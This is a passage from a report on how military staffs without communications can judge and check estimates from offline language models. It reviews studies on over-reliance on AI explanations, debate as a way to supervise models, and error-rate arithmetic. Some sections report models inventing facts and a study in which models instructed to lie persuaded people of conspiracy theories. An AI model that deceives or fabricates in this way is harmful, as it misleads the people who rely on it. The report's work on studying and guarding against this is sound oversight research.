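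### Readers who lacked part of the evidence

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested a similar situation in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*. Every question required two facts from two different paragraphs, and some readers saw only one of the paragraphs. In one example, the question was which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The model answered Alicia Vikander and showed a paragraph about the film. Vikander is Swedish, but the paragraph didn't mention it, so a reader who didn't already know couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

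The researchers analysed responses from 95 people recruited online. Each person saw ten answers, seven right and three wrong, agreed or disagreed with each one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who saw only one paragraph agreed with 89% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the second paragraph agreed with about as many of the right answers, 88%, but fewer of the wrong ones, 47%.

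Even when shown the missing fact, readers accepted nearly half the wrong answers. Their confidence in their mistaken judgements also rose, from 3.55 to 3.89, though the increase did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Highlighting the relevant sentences made no difference.

The group without the second paragraph could have disagreed, or at least given low confidence scores, when they lacked the evidence, but they mostly didn't. One participant noticed that a question concerned two games while the article covered only one, but still marked "certain", reasoning that the AI was right most of the time.

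In another version, some readers saw a second paragraph that was on the right subject but didn't contain the missing fact. They agreed with 60% of the wrong answers, about the same as readers who had no second paragraph. They agreed with 74% of the right answers, compared with 93% for readers whose second paragraph was useful. The unhelpful paragraph therefore made people doubt right answers without helping them spot wrong ones. A stored library can easily have this effect, because a search for the enemy tank battalion will return a passage about tank battalions whether or not it answers the question.

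These figures come from only three wrong answers per person, and the study used a small model that picked short answers out of a text. Goyal and colleagues did not expect the findings to apply directly to systems that write long answers.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Two later experiments used chatbots that write out their reasons. In the first, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online judged whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers, and half were false. Each person judged 20 claims with one kind of help. Some saw the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model), which had used the same ten passages to decide whether the claim was true. These readers had to rely on a summary of evidence they couldn't see,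 much as a military staff does when it loses its communications.

Overall, people who read the explanations got 74% right, people who read the passages got 73%, and people with no help got 59%. Readers of the explanations took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for readers of the passages. But accuracy differed greatly between the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and those it got wrong.

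| What readers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, readers did worse with its explanation than with no help at all. Asked for their reasons, readers often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they did not notice a difference.

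In this experiment, ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. A person who accepted all of them would have done slightly better than the readers who thought about its explanations, who were right 74% of the time.

Whether an explanation helps depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of its answers that are right, the figures in the table imply that readers of explanations can expect to score 87a + 35(1 − a) per cent, and people with no help 61a + 49(1 − a). Explanations therefore beat no help when a is above 35%, arguments on both sides when it is above 60%, and the passages when it is above about 70%. The calculation assumes that readers would behave the same way with a better or a worse model, which Si and colleagues did not test, and each condition had only 16 people. But a staff that has measured its model's error rate for each kind of claim can use the calculation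 to decide whether to ask for explanations, passages or arguments on both sides.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, repeated the test with more people and a newer model, GPT-4o. Their 308 American participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Participants tended to agree with Theta's wrong answers more than with its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a trial got wrong.

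| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a staff would want. But those sources were real pages that participants could open, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with what they read there.

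Without communications, a staff would still see a reference to a database but couldn't open it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, and they opened the links only about a quarter of the time. An unreachable citation may therefore make a claim seem more credible even though the staff can't use it to refute the claim. This is an inference, because the study did not test dead links. A program could prevent the problem by marking every citation that the unit's own machine cannot open.

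The participants' ratings are at least as worrying as their agreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 when the answers were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. In a command post, that question might be a request for information to division, sent in the next brief communications window, and an officer who is satisfied with the model's reasons may never write it.

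### Judges who cannot see the text

A staff can also let the model argue against itself. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges who had to answer two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Some judges questioned a single adviser, a language model that could read the story. The researchers assigned it the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Other judges read a debate between two such advisers who argued for opposite answers. A program marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations.

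Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly with no adviser, 78% with one and 88% with a debate. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got about 89% right on the same kind of question, so judges with a debate did almost as well as people who had the text. Language models acting as judges got 48%, 54% and 76% right in the same three conditions.

Khan and colleagues found that a language-model judge became less accurate when they made its single adviser more persuasive. The judge became more accurate when they made both debaters in a debate more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a similar pattern with human debaters, who were more skilled than the AI ones. Judges did better with the skilled debaters but worse with skilled single advisers. A staff reading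 one fluent explanation is like a judge with a single adviser, so a more fluent model could make its judgments less accurate.

In these experiments, the advisers had evidence that the judge lacked, and a debate can bring out what an adviser knows. Local models have no information about where the tanks are now, so these results don't show that a cut-off staff should stage a debate about every claim.

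The method suits questions that the unit's own documents can answer. An officer without time to read division's 300-page assessment could have the model argue from it that the enemy has bridging equipment, and then that it has none, have a program check the quotations, and read both arguments. In Khan and colleagues' tests the arguments came to at most 900 words, about four minutes' reading, so a staff might do this for one or two claims in a draft. The staff should expect accuracy below 88%, because the best debaters in those tests ran in data centres, and weaker debaters led to less accurate judgements.

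Si and colleagues showed readers ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim (last row of the first table), which is similar to a debate with a single turn. Compared with ChatGPT's ordinary explanation, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Readers mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT sometimes invented a fact to support the wrong side. Khan and colleagues' judges saw quotations that had been checked and were trained before judging, which may account for much of their better performance.

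### What a reader can test inside an explanation

Readers can sometimes reject a wrong explanation because it contradicts itself. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, 40.7% of the decisions that correctly rejected a wrong ChatGPT explanation relied on a contradiction within it. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave details that confirmed it. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions than when the explanations were consistent or absent. One of these explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is roughly half.

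Contradictions in an explanation are a good sign of error, but they are rare. Kim and colleagues found them in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. At that rate, a reader who looked only for contradictions might catch one of four wrong claims in a staff estimate. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had asked the model to defend the wrong answers, so the rate could differ for mistakes a model makes on its own. The model can do some of this searching, since models in the *Critical or Compliant?* tests flagged every contradiction in flawed reasoning.

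Besides looking for contradictions, a reader can check an explanation's arithmetic and any assumption about something the unit can see. The four claims in the battalion's draft differ a great deal in how much a reader can check in these ways.

The model's explanation for the 31 tanks is that the enemy battalion has three companies of ten tanks and one tank for its commander. The sum is right, and the explanation contradicts nothing else in the draft. But if the enemy has since changed to battalions of 40 tanks, with 13 in each company, an outdated model will give both the old total and the old company size, and they will still add up.

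This explanation is still slightly better than the bare number, because scouts are more likely to see a whole company than a whole battalion. If they count 13 tanks moving together under one commander, the assumption of ten per company is probably wrong.

The reasons given for placing the tanks in the wood help the staff even less. A good explanation names the source and time of the information, so the staff can check how old it is. They can also check whether the draft puts the same battalion somewhere else. Further reasons, such as that the wood offers cover, is near a fuel depot, or is the kind of place enemy doctrine recommends, make the position sound more likely without adding any new information about the tanks. An officer might reasonably ask the model to give only the source and time for claims of this kind.

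An explanation helps most with the two-hour estimate. If the model writes "40 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, by the main road, starting now", the staff can check the calculation and its assumptions separately. A driver who used a similar road that morning might think 30 kilometres an hour more realistic, which would reduce the estimate to an hour and 20 minutes. A map may show a shorter road. The only assumption the staff cannot check is the starting point, which depends on the 0600 report.

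If the model had answered only "two hours", the staff would have seen none of this. The explanation shows them which number to distrust, so they can replace it and redo the sum, though it doesn't make the original estimate right. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this situation, in which checking the model's work takes far less effort than doing the work from the beginning.

The judgement about nightfall falls between these cases. Suppose the model's reasons are that darkness will hide the tanks from drones and that the enemy's last three attacks came after sunset. If the battalion's log puts two of the three at dawn, the model has misread its material or invented a pattern. Readers can also look for contradictions. If the draft's equipment section lists no working night sights on the enemy's tanks, the tanks would have trouble fighting in the dark.

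Both reasons could be true and the conclusion still false. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the reader has to decide which exit has the shortest route. Drawing the route to one exit can't settle this, because the reader has nothing to compare it with, but drawing all three would. Likewise, reasons for waiting until dark do not show that waiting is the enemy's best option. The staff should also ask for the case for attacking at once, written to the same length, and read the two side by side. By Si and colleagues' figures, arguments on both sides help readers more than a single explanation when the model is right less than about 60% of the time. Small models have done badly on tactical judgement, so they may well fall below that level on this question. For well-known doctrine, where the model is usually right, a single explanation would probably be better.

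The staff can also turn the model's assumptions into things to watch for. If the enemy is waiting for dark, its tanks should still be under cover at noon. Tanks on the open road in daylight would count against the claim, and the battalion's drone can see the last 15 kilometres of that road. An officer can ask the model what the unit would see before sunset if the claim were wrong. None of the experiments described here included this question. The suggestion follows from the argument that an explanation is useful when it gives the reader something to check.

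### What a demand for reasons does to a small model

Asking for explanations takes extra time on a laptop and may also affect the answers. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested this in a pilot with the Brazilian Air Force. They gave three local models ten multiple-choice questions about radio waves and antennas, drawn from the air force's manual for identifying electronic targets such as radars. The models ran offline on a computer with a laptop graphics card and searched the stored manual before answering. Each model answered the questions twice, once justifying every answer in two to four lines and once giving only the letter of its choice.

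| Model | Correct, with a justification | Correct, letter only | Seconds per answer, with / without a justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 44 / 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 122 / 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 228 / 142 |

The smallest model did worse when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification led to the wrong answer. Since the model builds on its own text, a false reason makes a matching wrong answer more likely. This is plausible, and extra written reasoning also helped very little for the small model tested with it in the WARBENCH tactical tests.

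But a difference of two answers out of ten is very weak evidence. If Llama had a true success rate of 60% in both runs, its score on ten questions would typically vary by one or two either way, so five and seven would be ordinary results. The runs also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. It was 0.3 with justifications and zero without, so the randomness may have caused some or all of the difference. The increase in time is much more certain. For twenty claims, Llama would need about 15 minutes with justifications and one minute without.

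A staff can avoid most of this by asking for the answers first, at temperature zero, and then asking for reasons only for the few claims it plans to check. The justification then can't change an answer already given. The reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but by Fok and Weld's argument that does no harm as long as somebody tests them.

Four air force image analysts took the same test using only the manual. Three got all ten questions right and the fourth got eight. They took between 15 and 42 minutes, while Qwen took seven minutes to give letter-only answers. Four people are too few to establish how analysts in general compare with models, but the scores suggest that experts with the right manual and half an hour have little need for a model's explanation on questions of this kind. The analysts didn't read any of the models' output, so the pilot doesn't show how explanations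 would affect them.

### How far the civilian results carry over

None of these experiments tested a military staff that had lost its communications. Most participants were paid a few dollars to answer trivia questions on topics such as Neptune's moons, and an intelligence officer knows far more about tank battalions than they knew about those topics. That knowledge should help the officer check a model's claims about planning factors, doctrine and the enemy's habits. It helps much less with a claim about where a particular battalion is at 0900, because an officer without a feed has no better way of knowing that than anyone else.

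Personal knowledge can also mislead. In 46.4% of the cases where readers in the experiment by Si and colleagues rejected a correct explanation, they had relied on something they thought they knew, or on a guess. An officer who has studied the enemy for years may reject the model's correct figure of 40 tanks because he learned that the number was 31.

Higher stakes would probably make a staff redo the division and question the road speed, but they could not give it any new information about the wood. In one of the maze experiments, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent, but they could solve every maze themselves if they made the effort.

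Fatigue and workload, however, discourage checking. The Brazilian analysts rated the mental demand of writing a reconnaissance report by hand at 6.0 out of 7 on average, apparently in a quiet setting. Checking an explanation competes for the same attention. If the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues holds for officers, a staff that has slept four hours will check less and accept more of the model's estimates.

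Participants in the experiments had to accept or reject an answer, and could express doubt with at most a confidence score. The staff has an advantage because it can record a claim as unchecked and carry on. That is the correct response to the claim about the wood, however well written the explanation is.

The models in these experiments are also older than the local models units now carry. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o. A newer model will usually be wrong less often, but its mistakes may be harder to spot if it contradicts itself less, because contradictions were the clue readers used most.

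A study of persuasion suggests that newer models can persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several leading models. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Models arguing for the theory substantially raised belief in it, and models arguing against it lowered belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did those who heard the case against it.

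Nobody tells a staff's local model to lie, so this result doesn't measure how often the local model will mislead anyone. But the result fits the earlier finding that readers rate explanations of wrong answers as highly as those of right ones. A later correction reversed the effect, so a staff that has accepted a wrong claim may change its mind when division corrects it, if the link returns before the commander acts.

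Dantas and colleagues plan to have the Brazilian analysts write the same kind of report with the offline assistant, and to measure workload, ease of use, trust and willingness to adopt it. Those questionnaires will show whether analysts like the assistant, but testing whether they accept its errors would require giving them output that contains errors.

A unit can run that test itself in an afternoon. Suppose 12 officers, with no communications link, each read ten claims from a local model's draft with explanations, three of which the exercise staff have made false. If the officers accept 22 of the 36 false claims, the rate is 61%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because one officer's three judgements are not independent. This is too rough to compare two kinds of explanation, but it would show whether officers in this headquarters accept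 closer to one false claim in ten or six in ten. If the officers also note why they accepted each claim, the staff can see which kinds of reason misled them.

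## How far should a unit rely on an estimate it cannot check?

A unit can rely on a claim if the residual error, the chance that the claim is still wrong after every check the unit could make, is small enough for the decision that depends on it. In the example worked below, the residual error rises from about 1% to about 20% when a battalion loses its links, and losing the checks accounts for more of that increase than switching to a weaker model. A local model can still serve a cut-off staff well on stored facts and arithmetic. The staff should treat the model's statements about where the enemy is now as unconfirmed, and prefer actions it can undo until it can check them.

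### Calculating the residual error

The calculation uses three numbers. The model's error rate, p, comes from the known-answer test. The other two come from an exercise in which somebody plants false claims in a draft. The share of wrong claims that the checks catch is s, and the share of true claims that they wrongly reject is f. If officers catch 14 of 36 planted false claims, s is about 0.39. If they also reject 8 of 84 true claims, f is about 0.10.

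Residual error = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line of the formula is the share of all claims that are wrong and pass the checks. The bottom line is the share of all claims that pass the checks, right or wrong. The table applies the formula to 2,000 claims. All the inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| | Connected | Cut off | Cut off, with only an explanation to judge by |
|---|---|---|---|
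| Model's error rate (p) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong claims caught (s) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| True claims rejected (f) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 20 | 350 | 425 |
| True claims accepted | 1,710 | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Residual error | 1.2% | 19.7% | 23.0% |

In the last column, the explanation convinces readers of 95% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones, so the error rate among the claims they accept falls only from 25% to 23%. A check lowers the error rate only if false claims fail it more often than true ones do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, readers accepted explained answers slightly more often when the answers were wrong, which would push the error rate above 25%.

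Losing the checks adds more error than switching to the local model. The odds that an accepted claim is wrong are p ÷ (1 − p) multiplied by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f). Switching to the local model triples the first factor, and losing the checks multiplies the second by seven, so the odds rise 21-fold. The residual error would be 3.4% with the weaker model and the old checks, compared with 7.6% with the better model and the weak checks. On these figures, a unit with a limited budget should buy a dated library and a drone before a larger model.

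The formula gives an average, so each kind of claim needs its own inputs. It also doesn't show whether errors occur together. If the 0600 report is out of date, the estimates of the enemy's position, distance and travel time will all be wrong.

### Earned trust and having nothing else

An officer may accept a claim because the model has a good record on similar claims and a check would probably have exposed an error, or because the draft is all he has. He gives the same order in either case, but only the first reason makes the claim more likely to be true. Having no alternative can still be a sound reason to act, since a commander who waits for certainty may lose the crossing.

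An officer who came to trust the system while connected can keep accepting its drafts after the link is lost without anybody noticing, because the acceptance rate barely changes. In the table, staff accept 86.5% of claims while connected and 88.8% when cut off, although they should reject more claims when cut off.

Acting on an accepted claim is worthwhile on average if the loss from a wrong claim, divided by the gain from a true one, is less than (1 − R) ÷ R, where R is the residual error. While the unit is connected, the loss can be 85 times the gain and acting is still worthwhile. When it is cut off, the limit is about four times, so the same habit of acting on accepted claims can become a bad one. Moving a platoon to a better position is probably within both limits, but blowing up a bridge while friendly troops are on the far bank is, at best, within only the connected limit.

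An officer who isn't sure why he is accepting a claim can ask what would make him reject the next one. If he can name a page he will actually open or a scout he will call, he still has a way to check. If he can't think of anything, he should write "unchecked" beside the claim and add the model's measured error rate for that kind of question, if the unit has one.

### The alternative is a tired staff

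A staff that stops using the model still has to produce an estimate from memory, old notes and its own scouts' reports. Such estimates have an error rate too, and people rarely measure it.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes DASH 3, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which American, Canadian and British operators planned air operations in a simulated battle. People working without software tools typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best software tool took under a minute and reached 97%.

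The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tools against typical human performance, and the service running the programme reported the result. Planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests (Breaking Defense, 2026). The tools also had access to their data throughout. The human figure is still a useful warning, because about half of the operators' options failed even though the operators had a full simulated picture.

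A unit can easily measure how often its own officers are wrong. After a night exercise, the officers answer the same hundred known-answer questions as the model, without notes. If they get 35 wrong and the model gets 25, the staff should prefer the model on that kind of question, even when they cannot check its answers. Comparing the model's answers with the officers' would be better still. If the two sets of errors are independent, no more than about 15% of the answers on which they agree will be wrong, though errors from shared manuals would raise that figure.

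### Letting the model stand in for reach-back

Makers of offline systems argue that much of what a unit gets through reach-back is stored knowledge that a laptop can hold. They also argue that, because the network may be down for days and the expert unreachable, a decent answer now is better than a perfect one next week.

Jenkins, Leather and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Wearable Assistant for Simulated Reach-Back Support*, built a prototype on this idea and called its output "synthetic reach-back". The user wore a small computer on the forearm and a camera on a ring, asked a question aloud and heard a spoken answer. The language model ran on a nearby laptop, and the models needed at least 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. An expert wrote questions on geopolitics, radio communications and repairing an air base after an attack. Seven non-experts rated the answers, which averaged between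 3.61 and 3.93 out of 5 for accuracy.

The raters gave the highest scores to answers about short points of doctrine, such as the minimum runway strip for a fighter (50 by 5,000 feet), and the lowest to answers about matters of opinion. These scores are less informative than they seem, because raters without expertise can judge whether an answer sounds right but often can't judge whether it is right. The raters also agreed only weakly on accuracy (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). They read answers from a human expert too, but the published table gives only one score per subject, so readers can't tell how far the device fell short of the person it was meant to replace.

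The most instructive failure concerned bomb craters in runways. Doctrine defines only small and large craters. When asked what counts as a medium one, the device often gave a diameter of 1 to 10 kilometres, probably from general knowledge of natural craters. Anyone standing on a 5,000-foot runway would see that this was wrong, but staff would have no such clue if the device invented a figure for a battalion they can't see. Jenkins and colleagues point out that stored documents don't help to establish that something does not exist. If the handbook has no entry for an enemy unit, the unit may be new, the handbook may be old, or the question may contain a mistake.

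FitzGerald and colleagues, from the company behind EdgeRunner 20B, claim more broadly that local models can match or exceed cloud models on uses that include vehicle maintenance and the "synthesis of military plans". None of their four test sets covers plan synthesis, and EdgeRunner 20B did significantly worse than GPT-5 on the combat medicine set at the high reasoning setting.

Another test of planning went less well. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to draft courses of action for a battalion, using scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent and it had trouble interpreting data. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, also found inconsistency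 when they asked Microsoft's Copilot the same questions about military uses on different days and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. If division gives a staff two different answers to the same question, the staff can at least ask the analyst what changed.

For stored facts, a local model with a good library probably does better than an exhausted officer working from memory, but not clearly better than one with the manual and half an hour. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) write in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* that their system "matches the human score", but three of the four Brazilian analysts in their pilot beat it.

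The model's only information about the enemy's present position is the reports the staff typed in. The tired staff may know more, for example if one of them heard engines at 0300 and didn't write it down.

### Using the model only for claims the unit can check

A stricter rule is to accept from the model only what the unit can test, which doesn't require anybody to understand or trust the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) formalizes this idea mathematically for a reader who can't reproduce the model's argument but can question the model and check the details it supplies. Because the reader relies on checks with known failure rates, the protection holds even if the model is dishonest.

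Each check added to the proof catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a claim has to pass several small checks, such as the division, the route on the map and the state of the bridge. Each check passes 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones, independently of the others. If 25% of the original claims are false, the share of false claims among those that pass falls to 15% after one check, 4.6% after three and 1.3% after five, but five checks also reject 23% of the true claims. The right number of checks depends on whether a missed warning or a false one would do more harm. The paper tested its method only with language models in place of people, and nobody has yet measured how reliably human reviewers carry out such checks.

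The rule does cut the error rate. Suppose the staff can test eight of the 20 claims in a draft, and their tests catch 90% of the wrong ones. If they accept only claims that pass, about 3% of the accepted claims will be wrong. If they also accept the twelve they can't test, about 18% will be. But about nine of those twelve would be true, and they may well include the ones the commander asked about. A battalion that follows the rule strictly can use the model for arithmetic it can check, but not for questions it can't check, such as what is in a wood it can't observe.

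Checking part of a draft doesn't show that the rest is correct. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found, in experiments on sets of claims with known answers rather than real drafts, that a partial audit is least informative when a text is mostly right with a few hidden errors, and that it becomes less informative as the text grows. Suppose two claims in a draft of 20 are wrong and the staff check five at random, without making mistakes. They will miss both errors 55% of the time, and 76% of the time if the draft has 40 claims and two errors. The paper therefore recommends adding checks as the number of claims grows, or limiting the length. A staff with ten free minutes can more easily ask for eight claims than find time to check twenty.

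The main weakness of a rule against using the model's untested claims is that somebody will fill the gap, usually from memory, and a remembered fact doesn't become checkable because an officer said it. A staff that bars the model's unchecked claim about nightfall should hold its own intelligence officer's hunch to the same standard. A better rule would keep the untested claims on a separate page, written as questions, so that nobody copies them onto the map as facts.

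### Keeping the model away from consequential decisions

Defense One reports that the leading developers take a more restrictive view. It says Anthropic objected to battlefield use partly because models may invent missing data, and that OpenAI "appears to have similar concerns". The companies' own published statements are narrower.

On 26 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out two military uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). These were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He also listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses and offered to keep supporting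 them. He did not mention missing data or forward units. Anthropic may have made a wider argument about reliability elsewhere, but Amodei did not object in this statement to a staff using a model to help plan.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only contract that excludes edge devices because "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons" on them. Running its models in the cloud also lets OpenAI update its screening software and verify that nobody crosses its limits. Both reasons concern control over how the military uses the model, not errors in a staff's paperwork. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval, and a draft estimate leaves that decision with the commander.

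OpenAI's models can also reach the edge without this contract. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) describes significant interest from the US military and defence contractors in running such models offline. No developer monitors a model run this way. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them first. The military is therefore responsible for testing the models.

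So neither statement supports a ban on drafting estimates offline, and the case for a ban must rest on how models perform. The evidence for one is strong for the smallest models. Li and colleagues found that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters scored between 0.36 and 0.41 out of 1 on tactical decisions when the two sides were close in strength, and between 0.09 and 0.13 when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. In these lopsided fights, which a cut-off battalion may face, models often recommended early withdrawal or attacks that the force ratio could not support. The small models also recognised only 25% to 30% of the legal constraints that applied, against 82% to 90% for the three closed cloud models.

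Li and colleagues conclude that current models aren't ready for unsupervised use in tactical decisions, which does not rule out supervised use. A ban on 20-billion-parameter models would be based on extrapolation from these results.

A unit that bans the model also still has to make the decision. Blowing up the bridge on an unchecked claim is dangerous when the model's residual error is 20%, and no safer when the claim comes from an officer who is wrong 35% of the time. It makes more sense to base the standard of evidence on the action than on the tool. An irreversible order needs evidence from outside a person's or a model's memory, in addition to meeting the legal duties that come with using force. A ban does seem right for tactical recommendations from a 4-billion-parameter model, because they are bad enough to mislead a reader who would have done better alone.

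### Spending a brief or narrow link

A battalion with two minutes of radio time can't check every doubtful claim, so it should send the question whose answer could change what it is about to do. The value of that answer is the expected loss from the best decision the staff can make now, minus the expected loss from the best decision they can make once they have the reply.

Suppose at 0900 the neighbouring battalion asks to borrow the anti-tank company for 90 minutes. If the enemy tanks are still in the wood, they can't reach the crossing before 1100, and the company will be back by 1030. If they have moved up since 0600, the crossing could fall while the company is away. The staff put the chance of that at 20%. They assign a loss of 100 to losing the crossing and 10 to refusing the neighbour unnecessarily. Lending the company has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and keeping it has an expected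 loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so without more information they keep the company.

| Question to division | Chance the draft is wrong | Chance the reply is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the enemy battalion have 31 tanks? | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| Has it left the wood since 0600? | 20% | 90% | 5.2 |
| Will it wait for dark? | 40% | 70% | 0 |

Knowing the exact tank count would not change this decision, because the company should be at the crossing whether it faces 31 tanks or 40. If the commander were deciding how many mines to lay, a question about the count might be the best one to send.

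The question about the wood is worth asking because the reply determines whether to lend the company. If division answers that the tanks are still there, the chance that they are close falls from 20% to 2.7%, and lending the company becomes the better choice. If division answers that they have moved, the company stays. Allowing for the chance that either reply is mistaken, asking reduces the expected loss from 8 to 2.8.

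The analyst's answer to the question about nightfall would not change the commander's order, even though the question concerns the most doubtful claim in the draft. The commander should lend the company only if the chance that the tanks arrive within the 90 minutes is below 9.1% (10 ÷ 110). Because the analyst is right only 70% of the time, his answering that the enemy will wait lowers that chance only to 9.7%.

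*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) examines the same choice for people who can review only some of an AI's answers. It compared reviewing the riskiest answers first with starting where a review could do the most good. When a fifth of the answers could be reviewed, ranking by the value of review did better on three of four measures, one of them barely, and worse on the fourth. This is modest support for the principle, and the test used general questions with no military content.

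Sending a question can also reveal the command post to the enemy. If the chance of that is 5% and the staff score it as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 5 and asking is just worth it. At 6%, the battalion should stay silent. On a slow link, the staff should also divide the value of each question by the time it takes to send, which favours a short text about the wood over a photograph of it.

The staff can write the message before the window opens. It should name the decision and the deadline, and ask who made the last sighting and when, because there will be no second exchange. They shouldn't write "tell us only if something has changed", because on a failing link silence may mean that nothing changed or that the message never arrived.

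### Acting without the answer

Often a staff can choose an action that does less harm if the claim is false. The battalion could lend the anti-tank company on condition that it stays within 15 minutes' drive of the crossing, while the drone watches the last 15 kilometres of road, which gives up to 45 minutes' warning. Suppose the loss is 3 if there is no threat, because the neighbour gets less help, and 10 if there is one. The expected loss is 4.4, compared with 8 for keeping the company. A reply from division would now reduce the expected loss by only 1.6, so the radio can probably stay off.

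Waiting helps only if new evidence is on its way. It may be wise to wait twenty minutes for a scout to report, but waiting an hour with nothing due makes the staff's position worse, because the 0600 report gets older. Before deciding to wait, the staff should be able to say which report they expect and when.

Reconnaissance can answer some questions without help from division, and the same calculation applies to it. A flight is worth making if finding the road empty, or finding it full of tanks, would change the order.

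### Re-checking when the link returns

By the time the link returns, the battalion may have acted on dozens of unchecked claims. With a log, the unit can re-check the ones that matter. For each claim that led to an order, a clerk needs to record the claim, which model or person made it and when, what the unit did because of it, and whether the unit can still undo that action.

The staff should first check the claims behind actions that are still in effect, such as a minefield laid across the main road because the draft predicted that the enemy would come that way. The claim about the wood can wait if the company went out and came back safely. Next, the staff should check claims that have spread, such as a figure of 31 tanks that the neighbouring battalion has copied into its own estimate. If the figure is wrong, the staff should correct the battalion's own map and send the correction to everybody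 who received the figure.

Division should compare the claim with its records for the time of the decision. If the tanks are in a new position at 1400, that doesn't show that the 0900 draft was wrong. A claim that was wrong from the start counts against the model or the library, while one that was true but went out of date calls for a shorter expiry time.

The results also give the staff their first measurement of how well they did while cut off. If 4 of 20 accepted claims prove wrong, the residual error was about 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 38%. This figure reflects both the model and the staff's checks, because the staff had already thrown out the claims that failed those checks. They should also look up a few of the claims they rejected, because the log of accepted claims won't show mistakes such as an officer dismissing the model's correct warning of a second road to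 the crossing.

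## What do doctrine, policy and law require of a staff that cannot verify?

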